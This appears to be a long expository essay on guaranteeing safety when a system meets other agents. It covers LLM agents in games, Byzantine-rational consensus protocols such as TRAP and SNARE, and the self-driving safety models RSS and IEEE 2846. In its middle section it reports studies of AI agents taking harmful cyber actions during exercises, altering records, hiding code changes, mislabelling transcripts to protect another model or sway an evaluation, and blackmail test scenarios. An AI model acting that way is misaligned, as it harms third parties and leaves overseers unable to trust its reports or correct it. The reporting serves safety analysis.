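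That measure is easy to satisfy, however. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it counts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, two of the four possible outcomes. Kang therefore also described a cooperative equilibrium in the prompt, told each agent to expect the other to follow it, and measured how often the agents did. The plain model and the predict-then-respond model never followed it in the final rounds. Agents that used the full procedure followed it at least 99.5% of the time in every game. When the agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations, those using the full procedure followed the equilibrium 73% to 79% of the time, and the other two did so at most 15% of the time.

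In the full procedure, the model only picks the opponent's likely strategy from a fixed list. The surrounding program then simulates several possible replies and chooses the best. The success at cooperation is therefore partly due to the program, and is weak evidence of what a model would do without one. The two players were also copies of one model, which makes it easier for each to predict the other.

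The theorem guarantees equilibrium play only eventually, which matters a great deal to a designer who wants to assume it. In CORRIDOR, a robot that must reach Goal infinitely often can still do so if the other agent takes a thousand rounds to learn to give way. In a repeated version of CROSSING, a collision in round 3 violates safety even if play has settled down by round 190. Convergence can therefore support a liveness guarantee, but not a safety guarantee for the rounds before it happens, and the theorem puts no general limit on the number of those rounds.

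Equilibrium can also mean something different for agents whose owners control them only through prompts. In *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025), each player chooses a prompt, and the language model turns it into probabilities for the possible actions. The players are in equilibrium when none of them could do better with another prompt. The available prompts may not be able to produce every set of probabilities, so a player can be perfectly rational in choosing its prompt and still act in a way that would count as a mistake in ordinary game theory.

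A made-up version of one-shot CROSSING shows what this could mean for safety. Suppose the system always drives, and the other vehicle's owner can choose only between a careful prompt, under which the vehicle moves 2% of the time, and an assertive one, under which it moves 95% of the time. With the earlier payoffs, the owner's expected payoff is −0.2 under the careful prompt and −9.5 under the assertive one, so the owner picks the careful prompt. The system expects $0.98 \cdot 1 + 0.02 \cdot (-10) = 0.78$ from driving and 0 from waiting, so it keeps driving. Neither the system nor the owner can gain by switching, yet the vehicles collide in 2% of encounters. If the owner could choose the action directly, the vehicle would always wait and they would never collide.

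### Agents whose goals depend on the wording

All these analyses treat a language-model agent as having fixed goals, even if it pursues them imperfectly. Experiments give reasons to doubt that. Berdoz and colleagues ran their consensus game with two sets of instructions, one of which mentioned that malicious agents might be present. None were, and the task was the same, but the mention reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Kang also cites several studies in which small changes in a game's framing markedly changed how language models played it. An estimate of an agent's goals based on its behaviour under one prompt may therefore not hold under another.

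Agents may also ignore things their owners care about. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed a set of cybersecurity incidents in which Claude took harmful actions while working on exercises. The models only tried to solve the exercises, except in some cases where they tried to stop the task. For one incident, Anthropic's researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm. The models' goal was stable and known in these cases, but an outsider would probably have overestimated how much weight they gave to the damage they caused while pursuing it.

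In other cases, agents acted on goals of their own, against a user's instructions. A collection of case studies from Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person standing in for someone else, with aims such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. Anthropic also reports substantial progress in reducing such behaviour in its earlier tests, which involved blackmail scenarios.

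Anthropic considers the behaviour in the cybersecurity incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That may well be right, but a system that interacts with other people's agents has no access to their instructions. If its designer assumes that these agents do what their owners asked and avoid obvious harm, $B$ excludes both reckless agents and agents with motives of their own, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

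## Can a guarantee hold with a few arbitrary agents among many rational ones?

A designer can allow for some reckless or malicious agents without treating every agent as one. In a large group, it may be reasonable to assume that most agents pursue their own interests, some run the published program unchanged, and a few may do anything. Researchers in distributed computing have studied such mixtures since 2005, mostly for computers that must agree on a shared record, as in a blockchain. In this work, the "system" is the published program, or protocol, and the guarantee has to hold for the honest agents that follow it.

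### How many arbitrary agents a group can tolerate

A consensus protocol must ensure that no two honest agents decide differently, that the decision is a value somebody proposed, and that every honest agent eventually decides. The first two are safety properties and the third is a liveness property. Byzantine agents may stay silent or tell different agents different things. The usual network model is partial synchrony, in which every message arrives within some time limit but nobody knows the limit, so an agent can't tell whether another agent is silent or slow.

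Suppose that an agent decides on a value once it has seen signed votes for it from $q$ of the $n$ agents, a group known as a quorum. If up to $t$ agents are Byzantine, $q$ has to satisfy two conditions:

- The Byzantine agents may never vote, so the others must be able to form a quorum alone: $t \leq n-q$.
- Any two quorums share at least $2q-n$ members. An honest agent votes for only one value, so two conflicting decisions are possible only if every shared member is Byzantine. To prevent this, $t < 2q-n$.

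Adding twice the first condition to the second gives $3t < n$. This derivation covers protocols that decide by voting, but Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer proved in 1988 that no other protocol can tolerate more Byzantine agents under partial synchrony. With seven agents, of which two may be Byzantine, the quorum is five. The language-model groups that failed with one saboteur among nine agents were well within the $3t < n$ bound, so the bound does not explain their failure.

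The bound also assumes that the designer can limit $t$, which is hard to justify for copies of one AI model because they share their errors.

### Adding rational agents

A designer who knows nothing about the agents' motives has to assume that more than two-thirds of them are honest. Naderi and Gramoli (2026), in *STAKE*, call this unrealistic for blockchains, where agents can steal large sums by misbehaving. The Byzantine-altruistic-rational model, which Aiyer and colleagues introduced in 2005, adds rational agents, who follow the protocol only if no other strategy benefits them more. Altruistic agents are the honest ones, who follow the protocol even when doing so is against their interests.

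In *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs*, Kiayias and Stouka (2020) write that the original model assumes rational agents don't collude, follow the protocol if doing so is a Nash equilibrium, and expect Byzantine agents to do whatever hurts them most.

The assumption that agents do not collude is a strong one when they can talk to one another. In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern replaced it with two separate conditions, which *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) illustrates with small games.

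In one game, every agent picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. Any other combination gives everyone nothing. Picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two agents gain by switching together. A protocol $\sigma$, which assigns a strategy to every agent, is **$k$-resilient** if no coalition $K$ of up to $k$ agents has a joint deviation $\rho_K$ from which every member gains. In symbols, for every such $K$ and $\rho_K$,

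$$\exists i\in K:\quad u_i(\sigma)\;\geq\; u_i(\rho_K,\sigma_{-K}),$$

where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s expected payoff and $\sigma_{-K}$ means that everyone outside $K$ follows the protocol.

In the other game, agents sit at a bargaining table. If all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is $k$-resilient for every $k$, because leaving never pays, but one irrational departure ruins everybody else. A protocol is **$t$-immune** if no group $T$ of up to $t$ agents can make the others worse off, whatever it does:

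$$\forall i\notin T:\quad u_i(\tau_T,\sigma_{-T})\;\geq\; u_i(\sigma).$$

Resilience limits what deviating agents can gain, and immunity limits the harm they can do to others. A **$(k,t)$-robust** protocol is $t$-immune and also stays $k$-resilient after up to $t$ agents have deviated, the version that *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) formalizes. For all disjoint $K$ and $T$ within the limits, and all $\rho_K$ and $\tau_T$,

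$$\exists i\in K:\quad u_i(\tau_T,\sigma_{-T})\;\geq\; u_i(\rho_K,\tau_T,\sigma_{-(K\cup T)}).$$

An ordinary Nash equilibrium is the case $k=1$, $t=0$. A stricter version requires that *no* member of $K$ gains, which matters if the members who gain can compensate those who lose. Both versions compare payoffs, so they protect the specification only if the honest agents' payoffs fall whenever it fails.

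The $t$ arbitrary agents need not be malicious. Halpern mentions faulty computers, misunderstandings and unexpected goals as other explanations. A simple model of self-interest predicts that users of the file-sharing network Gnutella would share nothing. Almost 70% of them did share nothing, but 1% of the hosts supplied nearly half of the responses.

### Why robust equilibria are rare

Halpern notes that for any $k$ and $t$ beyond the Nash case, a robust equilibrium need not exist. Reynouard and colleagues give the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium, and mutual defection isn't 2-resilient because both players gain by switching to cooperation together.

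Byzantine agents cause a different problem, because a rational agent's best choice can depend on what they do. In another of Reynouard and colleagues' examples, employees choose between a slow server that always works, worth 1 to each user, and a fast one, worth 2 to each user if at most $c$ people connect and nothing otherwise. If $c$ employees use the fast server, a single Byzantine colleague can crash it by connecting. The slow server is the better choice for a rational employee if Byzantine colleagues overload the fast one, and the fast server is better if they leave places free. No choice is best in both cases, so no robust equilibrium exists.

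Reynouard and colleagues propose a weaker concept, in which each rational agent considers only its own deviations and prepares for the worst the Byzantine agents could do. Such an equilibrium exists in a large class of games. If the fast server has ten places and two employees are Byzantine, eight rational employees use it and the other rational employees use the slow one. But if there are no Byzantine employees, a ninth would gain by joining the eight, so this is no longer an equilibrium. An equilibrium for two Byzantine agents may therefore fail with fewer, and a designer who knows only an upper limit on their number has to check every number up to it.

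They apply this check to blockchain agents that are supposed to verify each block. Verification takes effort, so a rational agent would rather leave it to others, and following the standard protocol is almost never an equilibrium. Adding fines and occasional deliberate errors, which catch agents that don't verify, makes verification an equilibrium for all numbers of Byzantine and rational agents up to certain limits.

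Formal verification researchers have also studied this question. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) examines whether a given game has a robust equilibrium, allowing the non-deviating agents to lose up to a fixed amount $r$.

Robust equilibria are easier to find if a trusted mediator can collect everyone's information and tell each agent what to do. Halpern reports that if $n > 3k+3t$, agents can replace the mediator by talking among themselves, without knowing anything about one another's goals. With fewer agents, they generally need to know those goals and have a way to punish deviators.

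### TRAP: paying conspirators to betray one another

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022), in *TRAP*, go beyond the one-third limit by giving rational agents a reason to expose a conspiracy. They assume that a rational agent prefers agreement to no decision, and that only a split can tempt it. In a split, two groups of honest agents decide on different values, which allows the conspirators to spend the same money twice. The total gain is at most $G$, and the Byzantine conspirators leave all of it to the $k$ rational ones, who get $G/k$ each. The protocol then works as follows:

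1. Every agent pays a deposit $L$.
2. The agents run a consensus protocol with signed messages and treat its result as provisional.
3. If a coalition splits the honest agents at this stage, its members must have signed contradictory messages. A rational member that went along with the split can collect these signatures as a proof of fraud, which anyone can check.
4. Every agent broadcasts an encrypted commitment, which contains either a fingerprint of its provisional decision or a proof of fraud. Each agent then broadcasts a list of the commitments it has received. Only then do the agents release the keys.
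5. If enough fingerprints match, the provisional decision becomes final. If a valid proof of fraud appears, the agents draw one winner from those who committed a proof in time. The winner gets a reward $R$, the other exposed members lose their deposits, and a fixed rule settles which provisional decision stands.

Without the encryption, Byzantine conspirators could detect a planned betrayal and claim the reward themselves. That threat might be enough to keep the rational members loyal to the conspiracy.

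TRAP's guarantee requires

$$n > \max\left(\tfrac{3}{2}k+3t,\; 2(k+t)\right).$$

With seven agents, two rational and one Byzantine, both terms equal 6, so the condition holds. The paper's introduction gives an example of seven agents with one rational and two Byzantine, but the bound excludes that case because $\tfrac32+6=7.5$ exceeds 7.

The quorum is still five. The coalition of three can split the four honest agents into pairs and add its own three votes to each pair, which gives both sides a quorum. If one rational member withholds its vote, both sides have only four. One traitor is therefore enough. In general, the number needed is

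$$m=\left\lfloor \tfrac{k+t-n}{2}+t_0\right\rfloor+1,$$

where $t_0$ is the largest number of Byzantine agents that the classical bound allows, here 2.

The reward is $R=t_0L=2L$, which the deposits of the other two conspirators cover. Betrayal has to pay more than a half share of the gain, so $2L>G/2$, or $L>G/4$. Suppose that the gain is \$1,000,000 and each deposit is \$260,000. If the Byzantine agent goes through with the split, each rational conspirator faces these payoffs:

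| | The other rational agent stays loyal | The other rational agent betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Stays loyal | \$500,000 | −\$260,000 |
| Betrays | \$520,000 | \$130,000 on average |

Betraying is better in both columns, so it strictly dominates staying loyal. The designer has put the conspirators in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both betray, they gain at the Byzantine agent's expense, but the honest agents still agree and lose nothing.

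However, two rational agents who could bind each other to stay loyal would earn \$500,000 each. The robustness formula covers such joint deviations, so the guarantee depends on every conspirator remaining free to betray the others until the end.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also prove that some reward for betrayal is necessary. Under their assumptions, no protocol can tolerate a coalition of arbitrary and rational agents that includes a third or more of all agents unless enough of its rational members prefer to betray it.

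Betraying the coalition is less reliable when it takes more than one traitor. With 19 agents, six of them rational and three Byzantine, TRAP's condition still holds and the quorum is 13. The nine rational and Byzantine agents can vote with both halves of the ten honest agents, giving each side 14 votes, so a single traitor can't prevent the split. If the other rational agents stay loyal to the coalition, betraying it earns no reward. It is therefore an equilibrium for all six to stay loyal, and another for all six to betray.

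Srivastava and Gujar (2024), in *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority*, prove that running TRAP repeatedly, as a blockchain would have to, creates an additional equilibrium that ends in disagreement, and rational agents may prefer it. Their own protocol has honest agents detect the fraud and confiscate the deposits, so it doesn't depend on any agent betraying others. Following this protocol is a dominant strategy for rational agents whose only incentive to deviate is a gain from disagreement, provided that $t<n/4$ and $k+t<n/2$.

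Naderi and Gramoli also address repeated consensus. Their protocol needs only slightly more than a third of the agents to be honest, but each agent must lock up a deposit that exceeds $p^2$ times its liquid funds, where $p$ is the probability that an attempt to cut off part of the network succeeds. At $p=0.1$ the deposit must exceed 1% of those funds, even if Byzantine agents share their profits as bribes. However, $p$ is an estimate of the attackers' abilities, and the analysis assumes their attempts are independent.

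### SNARE: getting part of the guarantee from the quorum

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh (2026), in *WIP*, a work in progress from March, adapt TRAP to groups of $n=5f+1$ agents with quorums of $4f+1$, and call the result SNARE. Any two quorums now share at least

$$2(4f+1)-(5f+1)=3f+1$$

members. For two conflicting decisions, all of the shared members would have to sign both. A coalition of up to $3f$ agents is too small to do this, whatever its members want.

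With $f=20$, there are 101 agents and a quorum is 81 votes. A coalition of 60 faces 41 honest agents, and the most even split it can make is 20 and 21. The smaller group plus the coalition has 80 votes, one short of a quorum. A coalition of 61 could split the remaining 40 honest agents evenly and reach 81 votes on both sides.

The larger quorum has a price, since it is easier to block. The two conditions that gave the Byzantine bound show the trade-off for 101 agents:

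| Votes needed to decide | Smallest coalition that can cause a split | Silent agents the group can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 35 | 33 |
| 81 | 61 | 20 |
| 91 | 81 | 10 |
| 101 | 101 | 0 |

A large quorum isn't enough by itself, because consensus protocols make several attempts at a decision and an agent may vote differently in each. Suppose that 21 agents, about a fifth of the total, conspire. In the first attempt, everyone votes for value A, but the network delays messages so that only one honest agent sees 81 votes and provisionally decides on A. In the next attempt, the 21 conspirators and 60 honest agents who saw no decision vote for B, which also reaches 81 votes and causes a second provisional decision, this time on B.

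SNARE therefore adds one final round, in which every agent announces its provisional decision and waits for 81 matching announcements. This round happens only once, so the overlap argument applies to it directly. Value A can now receive at most 22 announcements, one from the honest agent and 21 from the conspirators. The extra round adds one message delay and raises the share of agents needed to cause a split from about 20% to about 60%, without any deposits. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh point out that it would do the same for any protocol with these group and quorum sizes.

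TRAP's protection against coalitions of less than half the group depends on assuming that agents dislike losing money. SNARE uses a counting argument to protect against somewhat larger coalitions, so the protocol's structure can provide some of the protection that seemed to require a rationality assumption.

The counting argument guarantees safety but not liveness. If 60 agents conspire and all stay silent, the other 41 can't form a quorum and never decide. SNARE therefore allows at most $f=20$ Byzantine agents and needs the other 40 conspirators to take part. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh assume that they do so because they prefer a valid decision to none. Liveness still depends on this rationality assumption, but if it fails in this range, the group stops making decisions rather than making conflicting ones.

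For coalitions of more than 60 agents, SNARE goes back to deposits and rewards for betrayal, which let the group of 101 tolerate up to 74 conspirators, at most 20 of them Byzantine. The deposits are small because a split now exposes at least 61 agents, whose confiscated deposits can pay for a large reward. With 45 rational and 20 Byzantine conspirators and a gain of \$10 million, a deposit of about \$11,500 per agent (0.115% of the gain) is enough. Stopping this coalition takes three traitors, so each wins the reward of 60 deposits with probability 1/3 and otherwise loses its own deposit. Betrayal is therefore worth about \$222,000 on average, just above a rational conspirator's equal share of the gain. With 74 conspirators, the deposit rises to about \$48,000.

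The limit of 74 comes from the draw for the reward. Once the agents have excluded 61 proven cheats, the remaining 40 need ordinary consensus to agree on a winner. They can reach it with 13 conspirators among them but not with 14, which is more than a third of 40. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh also relax the condition on the original TRAP, which they say can tolerate coalitions of up to five-ninths of the group instead of half.

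### Known gains, enforceable deposits and outside payments

Guarantees that rely on deposits require the designer to know how much conspirators stand to gain. In the example with seven agents, a deposit of \$260,000 is enough for a gain of up to \$1,040,000. If the gain is larger, a rational conspirator that expects the other to stay loyal to the conspiracy does better by staying loyal too.

Whether a guarantee can hold also depends on how rational agents stand to gain. Srivastava and Gujar prove that if rational agents profit from stalling the group or from censoring particular messages, consensus is impossible for coalitions of between a third and a half of the agents. Deposits are little help against stalling, because a silent agent leaves no contradictory signatures and, under partial synchrony, looks the same as one with a slow connection.

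Fines can also change what people want. Azouvi and Hicks (2019), in *SoK*, describe a study of nurseries that began to fine parents for late pickups. Parents treated the fine as a price for extra childcare and came even later, and they kept doing so after the nurseries dropped the fine. A deposit might likewise persuade some honest participants that cheating is acceptable if they are willing to lose the money.

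A deposit also deters cheating only if someone can take it away. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, study blockchains in which the same agents that might cheat also run the process that confiscates deposits. A large enough coalition can block its own punishment, so joining it can be an equilibrium however small the gain is compared with the deposits. It takes a larger coalition to do this than to split the chain. Because punishment can be blocked, Chung and Liu-Zhang see a role for enforcement from outside the protocol, such as a court. For AI agents, somebody with assets, presumably the owner, would have to put up the deposit.

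Finally, the calculations assume that nobody outside the conspiracy pays its members. Suppose an outsider offers each of the two rational agents in the seven-agent example \$30,000 if the split succeeds. If the other agent stays loyal to the conspiracy, staying loyal is then worth \$530,000 and betraying is worth \$520,000, so it becomes an equilibrium for both to stay loyal. A larger deposit restores the incentive to betray, but only until the outsider raises the offer enough. Under SNARE's counting argument, however, no payment enables 60 of the 101 agents to split the decision, although paying 21 of the 101 to stay silent would be enough to prevent a decision.

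## How do cars and robots limit the worst case they prepare for?

A car in traffic can't make other drivers pay deposits, and no quorum protects it from one reckless driver. It also can't guarantee that it will never be in a collision, because if cars surround it closely and all move in at once, it has no way to escape. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, remark that this situation arises on every highway with more than two lanes, so a car could avoid it only by staying parked. Designers therefore leave some physically possible behaviours out of $B$. Some fix the limits in advance, and others let the system adjust them as it observes the other agents.

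### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The three researchers worked at Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalizes the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The car does not have to avoid every collision, but it must never cause one, and it must be able to absorb other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS starts from five rules:

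1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof of safety because test driving would take too long. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would need about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

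For each traffic situation, RSS defines a safe distance and a "proper response" to losing it. When one car follows another in a single lane, the safe distance is

$$d = \max\left(0,\;\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right).$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most $a$ during that time and then brakes by at least $b_r$. The front car brakes by at most $b_f$. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

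Suppose that both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with $\rho=0.5$ s, $a=3$, $b_r=4$ and $b_f=8$ m/s². The rear car covers 15.4 m before it brakes and 124.0 m while braking, and the front car stops within 56.3 m. The safe distance is therefore about 83 m. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would vanish and the distance would be about 139 m. Changing one or two of the numbers at a time shows what the distance depends on:

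| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 83 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 94 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 139 m |
| Response time 0.3 s, acceleration at most 2 m/s² | 70 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 42 m |

The limit on the front car's braking is an assumption about somebody else, but the last two rows depend only on the system's own abilities. If the gap is too long, a designer can often shorten it by building a car that reacts faster or brakes harder, without assuming anything more about other drivers.

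The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction over time. No collision can occur while the distance is safe. As soon as the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond properly, which means accelerating by no more than $a$ for at most $\rho$ seconds and then braking by at least $b_r$ until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not set off until the distance is safe. The formula ensures that there is no collision during the response, so the next stretch of driving also starts from a safe distance.

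When many cars are nearby, the system works out its proper response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit. This takes little computation, but it works only because the rules never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider adding a rule that a car should speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. With that rule, a car might have to speed up for the car behind and brake for the car in front at the same time.

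With the 8 m/s² braking limit, a lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour if the cars are 5 m long and all keep the safe distance at 30 m/s. If they all allow for the car ahead stopping instantly, the lane carries about 750.

### Blameless, but still in a collision

If the front car brakes harder than $b_f$, the proof no longer applies, but the cars may still avoid a crash because the formula assumes only gentle braking by the rear car. If the rear car follows at 83 m and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car can stop in time by braking at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4. Even if the front car stopped instantly, braking at 7.3 m/s² would be enough, which many cars can manage on a dry road. The fifth rule requires the system to use this spare braking capacity, similar to the requirement that a controller keep trying to meet its guarantees after somebody has broken an assumption.

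The definitions also determine who caused a collision. The car at fault is the one that failed to respond properly once the distance became unsafe. This is usually the rear car, but not if the front car rolled backwards down a hill or reversed quickly into a parking space.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS as a set of contracts. Following each safety rule must prevent collisions as long as the other vehicles respect the five principles, and must never make the system itself violate them. The second requirement stops a car from winning by forcing others to break the principles, as the reckless vehicle in CROSSING did. The proofs also leave out events that no principle covers, such as a comet hitting the car in front.

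Hasuo sees the clear boundary of liability as a major benefit for manufacturers, who otherwise face open-ended legal risk. RSS guarantees no collisions only if everybody follows the rules. Otherwise, it guarantees only that a car following RSS won't cause one, which is less useful to passengers and pedestrians than to manufacturers and insurers.

RSS also avoids the crash in CROSSING that happens when both vehicles commit to driving first. Traffic law decides which car has priority, so two cars that follow the same rules cannot both claim it. RSS's third rule also requires a car with priority to yield when another car goes first anyway.

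### What the standards require

In April 2022, IEEE, an international engineering association, published a standard for reasonable limits that doesn't depend on RSS (IEEE, 2022). Standard 2846-2022 lists the minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers of automated driving systems must consider in their safety models.

The assumptions concern "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. In an overview of the standard, IEEE (2022) defines this as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard describes a set of common scenarios and lists, for each of them, the quantities that need a limit. For example:

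| Scenario | What the developer has to bound |
|---|---|
| Driving behind another road user | How hard it can brake |
| Driving next to another road user | Its sideways speed and acceleration, and its response time |
| Driving with a vehicle behind | How hard that vehicle can accelerate, how gently it might brake, and its response time |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road | Their speed, how fast they can turn, and their response time |

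Other scenarios cover oncoming traffic and junctions, with and without a clear view. At junctions, the standard accounts for road users who violate the right of way, so a stop sign alone is not enough reason to assume that the other driver will stop.

The standard lists the quantities but leaves the developer to find suitable values. It sets no pass or fail criteria for any scenario. IEEE's working group also states that errors in perception and prediction are out of scope, and that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

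IEEE (2025) then published 3321-2024, a recommended practice that helps developers choose values for a given context, update them as a situation develops, and check them against performance targets. An amendment, 2846a-2025, adds scenarios and types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported in May that its approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would appear in the summer.

### Choosing the numbers

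In early 2022, IEEE's overview found only two relevant assumptions in existing regulations. A German rule lets an automated vehicle assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², which gives the 94 m in the first table. A United Nations rule on automated lane keeping classifies any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. According to the overview, this implies a limit on what is foreseeable.

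The working group's review of 30 technical documents lists measured maximum speeds of 1.8 m/s for pedestrians walking, 4.6 m/s for people who cross a junction illegally, and 12.4 m/s for people who run across. Someone 5 m from the car's path would reach it in 2.8 seconds at 1.8 m/s and in 0.4 seconds at 12.4 m/s. A car that allowed for 12.4 m/s everywhere would have to drive very slowly past every pavement.

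Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, applied the method of IEEE 2846 to nearly three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany. The video showed 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. For each scenario, the researchers used the highest recorded value as the limit. In 328 cases where a car was behind another vehicle, the vehicle in front never braked harder than 2.01 m/s². The researchers had only three cases of pedestrians walking along the road in front of a car, and they warned that the limit for this scenario might not be representative.

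The figure of 2.01 m/s² shows why a recorded maximum makes a poor safety limit. At the campus speed limit of 50 km/h, with the same response time and braking for the rear car as before, a limit of 8 m/s² for the front car gives a safe distance of about 25 m, while a limit of 2.01 m/s² gives just over 2 m. (The second distance comes from the same equations of motion, because the formula itself assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car.) No driver had to make an emergency stop while the drone was recording. Even if the 328 cases were independent, harder stops could still occur in nearly 1% of encounters. Certad and colleagues suggest using their limits to set up tests, which is safer than using them to choose a following distance.

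### Who decides what is reasonable?

Data on how often people brake at 9 m/s² can't determine how rare an event must be before a car may ignore it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) applies this objection to RSS, which separates acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving. It calls these notions "fundamentally *social*" because they refer to what a particular society accepts. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023) adds that road users share responsibility unequally, in ways that depend on context and local norms. It proposes learning the shares from data instead of specifying them by hand.

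Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept most of this. They write that the meaning of "being careful" follows social norms that change over time and become clearer through court cases. They argue that regulators should set the parameters, since the values determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about the others. The proof works for any values, so society can debate them without redoing the mathematics.

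The reply addresses legitimacy well, although it is not yet followed in practice. All eight voting members of the group behind IEEE 2846 are companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox. Regulators occasionally attend as observers, and the standard does not fix the values. The reply also doesn't make the assumption true. If a regulator sets the limit at 8 m/s² and a driver brakes at 9, the system may be blameless, but the safety proof no longer applies. It is reasonable to set the limit by convention when it is used to decide liability, but it has to match what drivers do if it is used to predict their behaviour.

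### Reachability: the worst case in continuous motion

Fixed limits have to cover the most dangerous road user who still counts as reasonable, so they are too cautious with everyone else. A system that observes a particular driver's behavior could use tighter limits for that driver. Most methods for doing this build on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a way of computing worst-case guarantees for vehicles whose positions and speeds change continuously.

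Let $\ell(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, for instance the gap between two cars, so that $\ell(x)\le 0$ means a collision. The robot chooses a control $u_R$ (such as steering or braking) from the set $U_R$, and the human chooses $u_H$ from $U_H$. The function $f$ gives the state one time step later. The value of a state is then

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{\ell(x),\;\max_{u_R\in U_R}\,\min_{u_H\in U_H} V\big(f(x,u_R,u_H)\big)\Big\}.$$

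This is a zero-sum game in which the robot tries to maximize the smallest future margin and the human tries to minimize it. Let $V(x)$ be that smallest margin when both play optimally from state $x$. If $V(x)\le 0$, the human can force a collision whatever the robot does. The set of such states is called the backward reachable tube. An algorithm computes it by working backwards from collisions, just as Nim can be solved by working backwards from the end of the game, except that the states here are positions and speeds.

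*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* solves a game of this kind by hand for each scenario. If the rear car responds instantly, the safe-distance formula gives exactly the edge of the tube. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s and the rear car brakes at 4 m/s². The tube contains every gap up to 56 m if the front car can brake at 8 m/s², but only up to 37.5 m if the front car can brake at no more than 6 m/s². Shrinking $U_H$ therefore shrinks the set of states that count as dangerous.

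A safety monitor based on the tube lets the robot's planner act until the state reaches the tube's edge, then overrides it with the control that increases $V$ the most. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) calls this a least-restrictive filter and notes that the region outside the tube is the largest possible safe set. As with shields, any remaining excess caution comes from the size of $U_H$.

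The tube takes a lot of computation. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Deception Game* that exact methods have traditionally been intractable for more than five continuous variables. Modeling two cars in a relative coordinate frame already takes all five.

### The frozen robot

A robot that prepares for everything a person could physically do may have no move that counts as safe, which researchers call the frozen-robot problem. For example, a self-driving car joining a roundabout in front of another car needs the other driver to slow down a little, as almost any driver would. But the driver could instead speed up and steer into the self-driving car, so a safety monitor that assumes the worst case cancels the merge every time.

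Predicting the driver's path from their past motion alone does not solve this. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, point out that such predictions treat the driver as someone who ignores the robot. The monitor therefore does not account for the driver making room, and it still steps in.

In one simulation in *Deception Game*, a car had to pass a person crossing the road, who might be walking or riding a much faster Segway. A car that always prepared for both failed to finish within ten seconds in 54.5% of 1,000 trials (including a few collisions), even though the simulated person was just heading for a goal with some random variation.

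### Limits that adapt to the driver

Tian and colleagues keep the zero-sum game but change $U_H$ while the robot drives. At each time step, their monitor does the following:

1. **Model the driver.** The driver values speed, comfort, progress, keeping to the lane and avoiding collisions, with weights learned from recorded driving. The driver is noisily rational with parameter $\beta$. The driver also has one of two roles. A follower reacts to the robot's plan, while a leader acts first and expects the robot to react.
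2. **Infer role and rationality.** The monitor compares the last two seconds of the driver's motion with what the model predicts for each role and for $\beta$ = 0.1, 1 and 20. It then updates the probability of each combination by Bayes' rule.
3. **Predict.** It averages over these combinations to get a probability for each trajectory the driver might follow over the next two seconds.
4. **Drop unlikely behaviour.** It discards every trajectory with a probability of 0.001 or less.
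5. **Set the limits.** The strongest and weakest acceleration and turning in the remaining trajectories become the new $U_H$.
6. **Recompute the tube.** The monitor solves the reachability game with these limits. In practice it looks up the answer among tubes computed in advance.

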